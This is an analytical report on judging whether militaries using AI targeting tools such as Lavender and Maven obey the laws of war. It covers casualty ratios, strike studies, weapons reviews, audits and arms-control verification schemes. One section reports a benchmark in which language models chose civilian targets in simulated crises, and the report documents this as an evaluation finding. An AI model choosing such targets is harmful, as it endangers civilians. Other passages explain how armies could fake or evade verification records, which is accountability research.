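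Israel's best argument is that a list of named members is only a minimum, because it leaves out members whom nobody could identify and people who fought without joining either group. The intelligence sources who spoke to +972 agreed that the true number was probably higher. Oded Hen, a doctoral student in philosophy, adds in the Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026) that fighters in Gaza often wear no uniform and that some civilians occasionally take part in the fighting. Hen asks how to classify someone who stores ammunition at home or secretly holds hostages. If a few thousand of the dead fall into these categories, the ratio changes a lot.

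The best argument on the other side is that the higher Israeli estimates of militants killed may include civilians. Under Additional Protocol I, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is a civilian, and so, on most readings, is a man who fought last year but has since returned to his shop. The higher estimates also relied on field commanders, who had reasons to inflate them. +972 and Local Call found that a battalion in Rafah had recorded about 100 people it killed as "terrorists", though one of its officers testified that all but two were unarmed. The army's published total fell from 17,000 in August 2024 to 14,000 that October, so at least one of those figures was wrong, because a running total of deaths cannot fall.

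The named list looks like the better evidence, because a specific piece of intelligence supported each death that the army considered certain. A ratio of 5:1 is probably too high for the 53,000 recorded dead, since they must include some unnamed fighters, though counting unrecorded civilian deaths would raise the ratio. A ratio of 2:1 would require about 8,800 dead fighters missing from the list, roughly as many as were on it. The 1:1 ratio that Netanyahu suggested would require about 17,600, which is hard to believe.

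The ratio also changed during the war, which an average for the whole war hides. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) used data from ACLED, an organisation that tracks conflicts, for the offensive that began in March 2025.

Another dispute is whether 83 percent is unusual. Spencer wrote that civilians usually account for 80 to 90 percent of casualties in modern war, which would make 83 percent ordinary. But Adam Roberts, an Oxford scholar who investigated the 90 percent figure in 2010, found that one of its sources had counted refugees along with the dead. Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program told the reporters that such proportions are very rare for a whole war, though not for a single city or battle. She said that since 1989 Uppsala had recorded higher proportions only in Srebrenica, Rwanda and the siege of Mariupol. Pettersson's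 comparison is more reliable because Uppsala counts deaths in different wars in broadly the same way.

Hen's main argument, correctly, is that no ratio can show whether an army obeyed the law, but an extreme ratio is still a good reason to investigate. The ratio is even less useful for judging AI. Israeli forces used Lavender early in the war, but they also raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept for each target, so we can't tell from the ratio how much of the effect came from the software and how much from the orders.

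### Separating AI from everything else

To measure the effect of AI, an analyst would ideally compare two sets of strikes that differ only in whether AI helped. Analysts can try to approximate this with existing records through matching. They pair each AI-assisted strike with one planned without AI, against a similar target in a similar neighbourhood, at the same time of day and under the same orders, then compare how often the two groups harmed civilians.

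The result will be misleading if the paired strikes differ in some way that the records don't show. For example, commanders might use AI mainly against fleeting targets such as missile launchers, which are harder to hit safely, and this would make the AI look worse than it is. The analyst should also avoid matching strikes on anything the AI changed. If the software reduces harm mainly by recommending smaller bombs, comparing only strikes that used the same size of bomb would hide that benefit.

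Another approach is to compare an army's record before and after it introduces a system. This keeps the army the same, but other things may change too, so the comparison needs a group that didn't get the system. Suppose a brigade receives targeting software in March, and its rate of harmful strikes falls from 10 percent to 7 percent. A neighbouring brigade without the software goes from 11 percent to 8 percent. Both rates fell by three points, so the cause was probably something the brigades shared, such as a new order from headquarters.

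The closest thing to such a study is Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), a before-and-after comparison that The Intercept published with Airwars in November. It covers American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

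Deaths tripled mostly because the number of strikes more than doubled. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The change from one in seven to one in five could easily be chance. With so few strikes, a difference at least that large would turn up about a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed. Reliably detecting a change of that size would take roughly 680 strikes in each period.

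The number of strikes is itself uncertain. *Back Again* (2023), a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, used Airwars' records of 329 likely US strikes in Somalia, of which the military had claimed only 245.

A bigger problem is that Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. Until then, American forces there had needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened that rule and let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could explain more strikes and deaths without any AI. Iraq and Syria can't serve as the comparison group because Maven reached them in the same month, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the article.

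Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the data also don't show that Maven increased harm, and they concern an early version of the software. Palantir, Maven's supplier, told the reporters that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the summary of its reply contains no figures.

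Nobody appears to have published a study that matches AI-assisted strikes with similar strikes planned without AI, or a before-and-after study with a proper comparison group. The main obstacle is that outsiders can't tell which strikes used AI. In October 2019, during the raid that killed the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so for more than six years any study would have counted this attack among those without AI.

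Militaries themselves may not know which of their strikes used AI. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped to identify targets for a series of strikes in the Middle East. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) identifies a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, as the first civilian killed in strikes that the US had acknowledged were AI-assisted. But Central Command later said that it "did not know" about AI's part in the strikes. If it keeps no record of which strikes used Maven, its own analysts couldn't make the comparison either.

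## Legal reviews, published policies and tests of similar systems

Outsiders who can't tell which strikes used AI can still assess how carefully a military checks its systems before using them. They can look at legal procedures, policies, staffing figures and audits, and researchers can test commercial software that resembles what armies use. Most of this evidence concerns safeguards or accuracy, so it doesn't directly show whether one military breaks the law less often than another.

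### How a weapons review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires treaty parties to decide whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains this duty, which arises when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. An early review can be fairly light, and reviewers usually look harder once development begins. A state that buys a drone abroad must review it too, and can't rely on the manufacturer's word or another army's review.

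One of Buchan's examples is an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. The reviewer first asks whether Article 36 applies, which it plainly does, and then looks for a rule that specifically bans or restricts this kind of weapon. If there is none, the reviewer turns to general rules such as distinction and considers the vehicle's normal or expected use, but not every way someone might misuse it. Suppose tests show that the vehicle distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in the rain. The reviewer can approve it with conditions, which commanders receive as a checklist, so a weapon that has passed its review may be lawful to use only in some circumstances.

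The treaty doesn't say who must sign a legal review. Some states have standing committees, while others could leave reviews to a single ministry official. The ICRC (2019) reads Article 36 as requiring a standing procedure that examines a weapon's actual performance. Buchan thinks that a standing committee is optional and that even a field commander with a legal adviser could carry out a review, though probably not of complex AI. His doubt about complex AI seems right, because a legal adviser in the field can't question the engineers who trained the model. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Rossi argue that the legal and technical assessments of AI become one, since someone has to translate the law into specifications that a machine can follow.

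Reviewers have traditionally left the law of targeting to the people who use the weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Same but Different* explains that they examined the weapon's own characteristics because nobody could foresee every situation in which a soldier might misuse it. This approach works well enough for a rifle but badly for a weapon that selects its own targets, because no soldier chooses the target at the moment of attack.

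### Updated software and decision-support systems

A missile usually stays much the same for years after its review, but a company can retrain a recognition model every month. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but turning a program that defends a state's own networks into one that attacks an enemy's would. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their working lives. Britain's defence ministry promises another review after any change in a system's use or capability.

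It can be hard to know whether a change is material. Suppose a company retrains a drone's software on winter footage. The drone still does the same job, so a lawyer might reasonably see no need for a review, but the new version may now mistake snow-covered tractors for armoured vehicles. Only a test would reveal this, so an army needs to test every update before its lawyers decide whether to review it.

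Decision-support systems are not weapons, but Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, which lawyers commonly define as equipment with a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. Buchan concludes that Lavender and Gospel meet this definition because they help people identify targets, whereas a program that only helps a ship navigate does not.

The United States requires legal reviews only for weapons and weapon systems. Buchan would treat Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system, because an unbroken chain runs from detecting a rocket to shooting it down. Maven passes recommendations to people who may then use any of several weapons, or none, so by the same reasoning it probably falls outside the American requirement. Pentagon lawyers may still examine it under another procedure.

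Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, find another legal basis for reviewing such software in Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to "ensure respect" for the laws of war. They argue that a state which fields military AI without checking that it can be used lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to ensure that respect. The Article 1 duty also binds states outside Additional Protocol I and isn't limited to new weapons.

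### What five governments publish

Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites, although more than 170 have joined Additional Protocol I, which requires such reviews. Two of the known reviewers, the United States and Israel, aren't parties, so at most about one party in ten is known to conduct them. Others may hold reviews without announcing them.

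Even the states known to review weapons publish little about the process, and they usually classify the reviews. Australia has released its guide to the process, and Britain has released a short description. In 2022 Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States proposed a list of good practices. Goussac and Liivoja think states could build confidence by explaining when they review weapons and what standards they apply, while keeping the results secret. This would help show that a procedure exists, but not that a reviewer has ever rejected a weapon.

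The United States publishes unusually detailed rules. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. The directive covers weapons but not software that recommends targets. In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed requiring the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, which an analyst at the Hudson Institute called a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

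Britain reviews foreign equipment even if another country's forces have already reviewed it. Its 2022 policy on military AI rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American wording. In 2024 it published a directive, JSP 936, that applies to AI throughout the defence ministry, not only in weapons.

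Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that legal reviews were "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare. It doesn't appear to have published a detailed account of its procedure, or a directive like the American one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its lawyers formally reviewed Lavender before officers used it.

Russia and China are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so their duty to hold reviews is clearer than Israel's or America's, but they publish less than those two countries about how they approve weapons. In 2023 Russia gave the UN talks on autonomous weapons an outline of its defence ministry's approach to weapons that use AI. In 2022 China proposed that states treat an autonomous weapon as unacceptable if it is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by itself. If a weapon must have all five features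 to count as unacceptable, the proposal would forbid very little, because hardly any army wants a weapon it can't stop.

International declarations don't distinguish these governments much either. In February 2026, the United States, Israel, Russia and China all refused to sign the declaration at the third summit on responsible military AI, according to CIGI.

A comparison of published policies alone would favor the United States and Britain. But policy documents are easy to write, and a government can leave one in place while it dismantles the offices that carry it out.

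### Evidence that is harder to fake

A careless military can promise to obey the law as easily as a careful one. Stronger evidence comes from actions that a careless military would find expensive or painful to imitate, such as employing specialists for years, publishing an investigation that blames its own officers, or compensating its victims.

The American civilian-protection programme shows that spending does not always follow policy. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions for preventing and responding to civilian harm. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. That month two senior officials proposed major changes to the plan. Hegseth had not announced a decision on them by April 2026, but in the meantime the department's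 offices stopped funding a database for civilian-harm reports, the steering committee stopped meeting, and many staff left or moved to other work. By the end of September 2025 the department had not fully implemented any of the objectives.

The Pentagon's inspector general warned that the department might no longer comply with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The undersecretary for policy rejected a recommendation to write a plan for complying.

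ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the civilian-protection programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command, which ran the Iran war, went from 16 programme staff to one. The senators who wrote to Hegseth put the earlier number at ten but agreed that one was left. The command had said it needed at least nine and warned in a memo that cuts would bring "increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth had asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, and two refused all three options.

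The Pentagon's civilian-protection effort had cost about $80 million, a tiny part of its budget. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which handles training and research, shrank from 40 people to nine. Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, report that the United States had co-founded a civilian-protection group but that no American delegation attended the group's September 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters.

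These cuts are strong evidence that American safeguards weakened after early 2025. The written policy stayed in force throughout, so someone who read only the policy would not have noticed the change. The decline may be partly reversible. In April 2026 the undersecretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, and ProPublica reports that the commanders supported this.

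Staff numbers still measure only effort. An office of 200 people can be useless if commanders ignore it, and a government could fund one mainly for show. This makes Central Command's memo useful, because it came from officers who worked with the programme and wanted to keep it.

A government that pays compensation usually has to accept that its forces caused the harm. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) reports that Britain awarded £32 million in more than 6,600 cases from Iraq and Afghanistan, or roughly £4,800 a case. The Dutch defence ministry took ten years to apologise and offer compensation for an airstrike on a university building in Mosul. The Pentagon often reported making few or no condolence payments, even when it admitted harm and Congress had provided the money.

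The size of the payments would be a poor basis for ranking militaries. A large total may mean a military harmed many people or that it was unusually willing to pay. Governments also pay for lawful attacks, and some pay only under pressure. In 1988 an American warship with the new Aegis air-defence system shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million after eight years of litigation.

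### The audit of the Pentagon's AI projects

On 14 October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon follows its guidelines for responsible AI. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo whose six tenets cover matters such as oversight, verification and the monitoring of systems in use. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different AI project. Some projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions.

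Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. The division that helps staff apply the guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had hired only three by February. GAO recommended clarifying responsibilities and fixing the understaffing. The Pentagon agreed but had not made the changes by 22 October.

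The officials were describing their own projects, so they had little reason to exaggerate the shortcomings. But GAO examined only ten of more than 300 projects. Even if it had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The tenets are guidance, not law, so departing from them does not make a system unlawful. The audit is good evidence that the Pentagon applies its AI safeguards unevenly, but it provides little information about how accurate the systems are.

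### The transparency penalty

Nearly all the damaging facts about the Pentagon's safeguards came from American auditors, officials and documents. Nobody appears to publish comparable audits of Russian or Chinese military AI, so an analyst who only counted known failures would rank the United States last. This transparency penalty makes a military that publishes its failures look worse than one that hides them.

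The same thing happens with casualties. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that excludes deaths from its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). A government that killed as many people and admitted nothing would have a cleaner official record. This can also distort one military's record over time. If the Pentagon has fewer people to investigate reports of civilian deaths, it will probably confirm fewer deaths, and its record will seem to improve even though its safeguards have weakened.

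Analysts could try to correct for this by estimating the share of deaths each military admits and scaling up its count accordingly. ProPublica attributes all 153 of those deaths to the campaign in Yemen, where Airwars counted at least 224, so the Pentagon admitted about two-thirds of Airwars' minimum. But the American share varied enormously even within the war against ISIS, and the method cannot work for a military that admits no deaths.

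A simpler correction is to use only the kinds of evidence that exist for both sides, such as outside investigations of attacks. This treats both sides alike, but it discards the audits and staffing figures, which are the best public evidence about safeguards. It reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because outside investigators also find it harder to work in closed countries.

Another option is to give a military credit for publishing its problems, though nobody knows how much credit to give. Giving credit makes some sense because releasing an embarrassing audit can hurt the military that releases it, and a military that studies its mistakes has a better chance of fixing them. But a military can publish a problem without having fixed it, and the inspector general's recommendations were still unresolved when the evaluation came out.

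An army's silence can also be a bad sign, but less so when disclosure would help an enemy. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom described how buyers in a market can come to distrust silent sellers. Sellers with the best goods prove their quality, which makes buyers suspicious of everyone else. The next-best sellers then have a reason to prove theirs, and so on until only the worst stay silent. This argument depends on sellers losing little by proving quality. An army that publishes its drone's test results may show the enemy how to fool the drone, so even careful armies have a good reason to keep quiet. Silence about a drone's accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that something is wrong. It is more suspicious for an army to withhold the number of lawyers it employs, because that number would hardly help an enemy.

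The best correction is probably to estimate a range for the more secretive military. If four of ten American projects fall short of a standard and an adversary's figure could be anywhere from zero to ten, the evidence doesn't support a ranking. The drawback is that analysts who follow this rule will seldom be able to rank one military above another.

### Testing models that anyone can use

Researchers don't need a military's permission to test commercial AI. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) tested how three general-purpose language models choose targets: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. The models played rival nations in 90 simulated crises set in three regions of the world, choosing actions from a catalogue over a series of turns.

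Drinkall measured how often the models chose civilian targets and how often they chose dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces. A third measure, the simulated non-combatant casualty value, captured how much civilian harm the models would tolerate. It adapts a number that military planners use to set limits on expected civilian casualties.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.90. LLaMA's average casualty value was 28.4, compared with 17.6 for Gemini. The average value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after a turn or two would have made the models look more restrained than they were.

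The comparison between models is useful because all three faced the same scenarios, as real armies almost never do. It suggests that a military's choice of supplier could affect how many unlawful options its planners see. But it doesn't establish how many unlawful attacks would follow, because an officer in a real headquarters might reject every civilian target the model proposed or approve them all. Newer models have also replaced the three that Drinkall tested.

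Militaries use close relatives of such models. Drinkall lists Defense LLaMA, a version of LLaMA 3 that Scale AI adapted for military planning, and notes that GPT-4o received clearance for classified use in January 2025. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief AI officer about Grok, xAI's chatbot. The officer said that a government version had contributed to workflows in Maven during the Iran war, when US forces used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. "Contributed to workflows" could mean anything from recommending targets to summarising reports.

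### Why the results may not carry over

LLaMA's poor score doesn't show that Defense LLaMA would also choose civilian targets. Scale AI made Defense LLaMA by training LLaMA further. Training on legal manuals might make the model more careful, while training it to stop refusing military requests might make it less so. Drinkall does not claim that the benchmark can "predict the behaviour of proprietary systems adapted for military use".

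Two armies can also use identical software and get very different results. Suppose a program scans 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which are military. With a strict threshold, it flags 40 military vehicles and five civilian ones, so 11 percent of the vehicles it flags are civilian. If an officer who wants more targets lowers the threshold, the program flags 48 military vehicles and 95 civilian ones, and the civilian share rises to 66 percent.

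The program's error rate depends on the setting as well as the threshold. If the army moves the program to a district where only five of the 1,000 vehicles are military, and restores the strict threshold, it will flag about four military vehicles and five civilian ones. More than half of its suggestions will then be wrong, even though it recognises each kind of vehicle as well as before. An outsider would need to know the threshold and roughly how many of the vehicles there were military to predict the error rate in the field.

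Real conditions are more complicated because the program's ability to recognise things also changes. In early tests, Maven's accuracy roughly halved in snow. Human Rights Watch argues that simulations and formal methods can only partly assess AI systems. Bruun and Goussac, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, write that even a well-designed system can be involved in violations if its operators don't understand its limits.

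An exported weapon's record is also weak evidence of how well the exporter's own forces obey the laws of war, because the buyer may receive different software, writes its own rules of engagement and trains its own operators. Responsible Statecraft argues that the United States and other NATO countries export their approach to military AI without the ethical oversight meant to limit it at home. If so, a buyer's bad record could result more from missing oversight than from bad software. A captured drone does come from the military being assessed, but it is a single unit running one version of the software.

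Test findings about physical limits carry over best. A drone with a large warhead and no way to call off an attack has those limits whoever operates it. A general weakness, such as poor recognition of objects that were rare in the training data, probably carries over to similar systems, though it may be larger or smaller in them. Results that depend on thresholds, orders or training carry over worst, and these factors often determine whether an attack is lawful.

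Militaries could run much more informative tests on their own systems. Just Security describes two bills in the US Senate that would require some such tests. Adam Schiff's bill would require the Pentagon to test AI weapons in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence. Elissa Slotkin's would require the Pentagon to show that systems used in attacks make errors no more often than trained human operators. Outsiders would learn from such tests only if the Pentagon published the results and the conditions of each test.

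## What arms control verification can add

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union learned to check each other's secret weapons without trusting each other. Their methods could give limited help in checking claims about military AI. The methods worked best on things that inspectors could count or measure, such as missiles, whereas a claim that an AI obeys the laws of war is largely about its decisions.

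### How rivals check each other

A state can check a rival without the rival's help by using its own satellites, sensors and other remote tools, known as national technical means. In the 1970s the superpowers relied on this method to verify agreed limits on missiles and missile defences. Missile silos suited it because they are large, can't move and take a long time to build. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the think tank CNAS of past attempts to restrict weapons, lists some agreements with no formal verification at all, such as the 1899 ban on expanding bullets.

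Many treaties add declarations, in which each side states what it has and where, so the other side has specific claims to check. If a state declares 40 launchers at a base and satellite photos show 45, its rival has found a violation or a mistake and can demand an explanation. Some treaties also allow inspections. Under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

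Inspectors usually work under managed access, which means agreed limits that let them answer one question without seeing other secrets. New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' shape. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state remove papers, shroud equipment and log off its computers before inspectors come in. That is an awkward precedent for AI, because inspectors would need to see the computers.

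How much checking is enough is a political question as well as a technical one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt, and how much spying, each government was willing to accept, rather than a scientist's calculation. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests.

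### Telling two missiles apart

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two as identical from the outside. But an SS-20 carried three warheads, while an SS-25 carried one.

Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through the wall of a missile's launch canister. American inspectors measured these neutrons without opening the canister. A missile with three warheads produces a different pattern from a missile with one, so the inspectors could tell which was inside.

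This was a good test because it used a physical sign to answer one question. The Soviet Union could not easily alter the sign, since the neutrons came from the warheads. The readings were too crude to reveal much about the warheads' design. A missile that passed the test also could not be turned into an SS-20 the next day.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can sometimes work out what parts of a neural network do, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive.

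### Why software is harder to check

A drone that needs a person's command to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, because the only difference may be the software. The physicist Jürgen Altmann warns that even if an army let inspectors read the code, it could load a different version soon after the visit. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) also quotes the view of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that arms control of AI-enabled weapons is "currently technically unverifiable". The Center for a New American Security points out that an army can update the software of a whole fleet far more quickly than it can build missiles.

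CNAS suggests that states could limit physical features instead, for instance by banning all small armed drones regardless of their software. Inspectors could also check physical features that matter for precautions, such as the size of a drone's warhead and whether an operator can call off an attack.

A second difficulty is that the laws of war mostly govern how weapons are used. Inspectors could settle their question by confirming that a canister held an SS-25, but inspectors who approve a drone's software still don't know whether a commander will send the drone over a crowded market. CNAS found that complete bans on a weapon have usually held up better than rules that allow it in some circumstances. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and aerial bombing allowed some uses and forbade others, and both collapsed in wartime. Distinction and proportionality also permit a weapon in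 some circumstances and not in others. States often follow such rules without inspectors, but that doesn't help an outsider check whether they did.

Treaty inspectors also check whether each party keeps a rule, not which party keeps it better. If a treaty required a person to approve every drone attack and both armies passed inspection, nobody would learn from the inspections which army's pilots killed fewer civilians. If only one army passed, outsiders could rank the two on that rule but not on the laws of war as a whole.

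Arms controllers have also aimed to catch larger violations than a single unlawful strike. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, that verification should reveal any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond. Fifty hidden missiles might be militarily significant, but a strike on one school doesn't change the balance of power, so a verification system could miss it and still meet Nitze's standard.

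### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way around the software problem. They wanted a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but still allow armed drones under human control. Since nobody can show in advance that a drone has no autonomous mode, they suggested checking afterwards that a person ordered each attack. Their system has five steps:

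1. The operator's console saves the video and data that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps this record.
2. A program calculates the record's hash, the kind of short code that investigators use to detect tampering with saved videos. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash along with the time of the command.
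3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires. The command must come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on regular visits.
5. If someone later questions an attack, the army hands over the record. The inspectors calculate its hash again and compare it with the one they collected.

In an invented example, an army's log says, "Target 88, approved 03:14, viewed for 8 seconds", and the hash of that entry begins 5b1e90. The inspectors receive the hash but not the log. A month later, target 88 turns out to have been a clinic, and a colonel changes the 8 seconds to 80. The hash of the altered entry begins c4072d, so inspectors who check it will know that someone changed the log. The colonel can't hide the change by trying other wordings, because finding a false entry with the original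 hash would take far more computing power than any army has.

When an entry is this short, an enemy who obtained its hash could guess thousands of likely entries, calculate the hash of each and see which one matched. The army can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before calculating the hash, and keeping the number secret until it opens the log. A record that includes video is already too complicated to guess.

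Altmann later worked out more of the details. Inspectors would wait until a record no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. They would pick some attacks at random and others that looked suspicious, such as one in which a drone reacted faster than a person could. If 20 of an army's 1,000 records would reveal a breach, inspectors who opened 100 at random would have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one.

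### What sealed records could prove

Such records would be excellent evidence about distinction because, unlike the published drone videos from Kherson, they would cover every attack, including those an army would not want to make public.

Gubrud and Altmann mainly wanted to prove human control, but human control doesn't make an attack lawful. The Kherson pilots, for example, would have passed a test for human control.

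Proportionality is harder to judge from these records. The main record would begin just before the operator selects a target, but a commander may have weighed the expected civilian deaths at headquarters the day before. In a case like Minab, the record from the launch console might show little more than a set of coordinates and a sailor's hands. Sealing the target file, the estimate of civilian casualties and whatever Maven displayed would be much more useful. An army can hash a database log as easily as a video, so the method could also cover decision-support systems.

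The hashes themselves would reveal very little, but the times stored beside them would show how many attacks an army had made and when. Gubrud and Altmann therefore seem slightly too optimistic when they say that a thief who stole the hashes would get only "strings of gibberish". An opened record would expose more, including how well the army's sensors perform and how its operators work.

An army could cheat by sealing a false record, for instance by having an operator press a button on camera after software had already made the decision. It could also use drones that it never registered. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, and inspectors could hardly visit them all.

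Jamming would complicate verification even for an honest army. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* describes a belt near the front where jamming routinely cuts the link between drone and operator, so human involvement in an attack often ends hundreds of metres from the target. The second glass box might then never receive the hash, and inspectors could not easily tell a jammed drone from an autonomous one.

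In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argued that records, routine inspections and national intelligence together would deter states from cheating. But Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still needed to study cheating systematically, so it's too early to be confident that these measures would deter them.

One advantage of the scheme is that an army could start it without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and later confirm that a recording was authentic. An army could then clear itself of a false accusation, which would have helped whichever country did not strike Lamerd. An army that sealed its records and refused to open one of them years later would also find it harder to claim that secrecy still protected its troops.

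### Inspecting part of a weapon

Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only the parts of a weapon that matter. He divides a system into "verification zones", whose code or hardware inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. Inspectors assume that AI may be running anywhere in a quarantine zone. He compares this to an iPhone, where Apple would probably let outsiders read the code of the flashlight app long before that of the whole operating system.

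On a drone, the weapon-release system would be a verification zone, while navigation and image recognition could stay in quarantine zones. Inspectors would trace every path by which a command to fire could reach the weapon-release system. AI might be able to fire the weapon if any of those paths started in a quarantine zone, but not if the only path started at a person's controls.

Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for AI chips and tracing what they connect to. To keep a weapon compliant after the visit, inspectors could record the hash of the approved software and check it later. They could also attach a monitor that picks up the faint radiation electronics emit when they run code, since a change in the pattern might mean someone had changed the program.

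At best, an inspection like this would prove that AI could not fire the weapon. That isn't evidence of good distinction, because a person might be worse at choosing targets than the machine. A weapon could even fail the inspection because of a useful safeguard. If image-recognition software in a quarantine zone could block a shot when it detected a child, inspectors might have to conclude that AI had some control over firing. Lavender would pass easily, since it had no connection to a trigger. The inspection would also provide no evidence about proportionality.

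To be inspected, an army would have to expose its weapon-release code, which might show an enemy how to jam or disable the weapon. The army could cheat by showing inspectors a clean drone and flying a different one, or by putting the AI in the ground station, where its commands could look just like an operator's. Mittelsteadt accepts that a determined state could probably cheat. He thinks inspections are still worthwhile because they make cheating harder and leave the cheater unsure of getting away with it.

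### Monitoring the data centres

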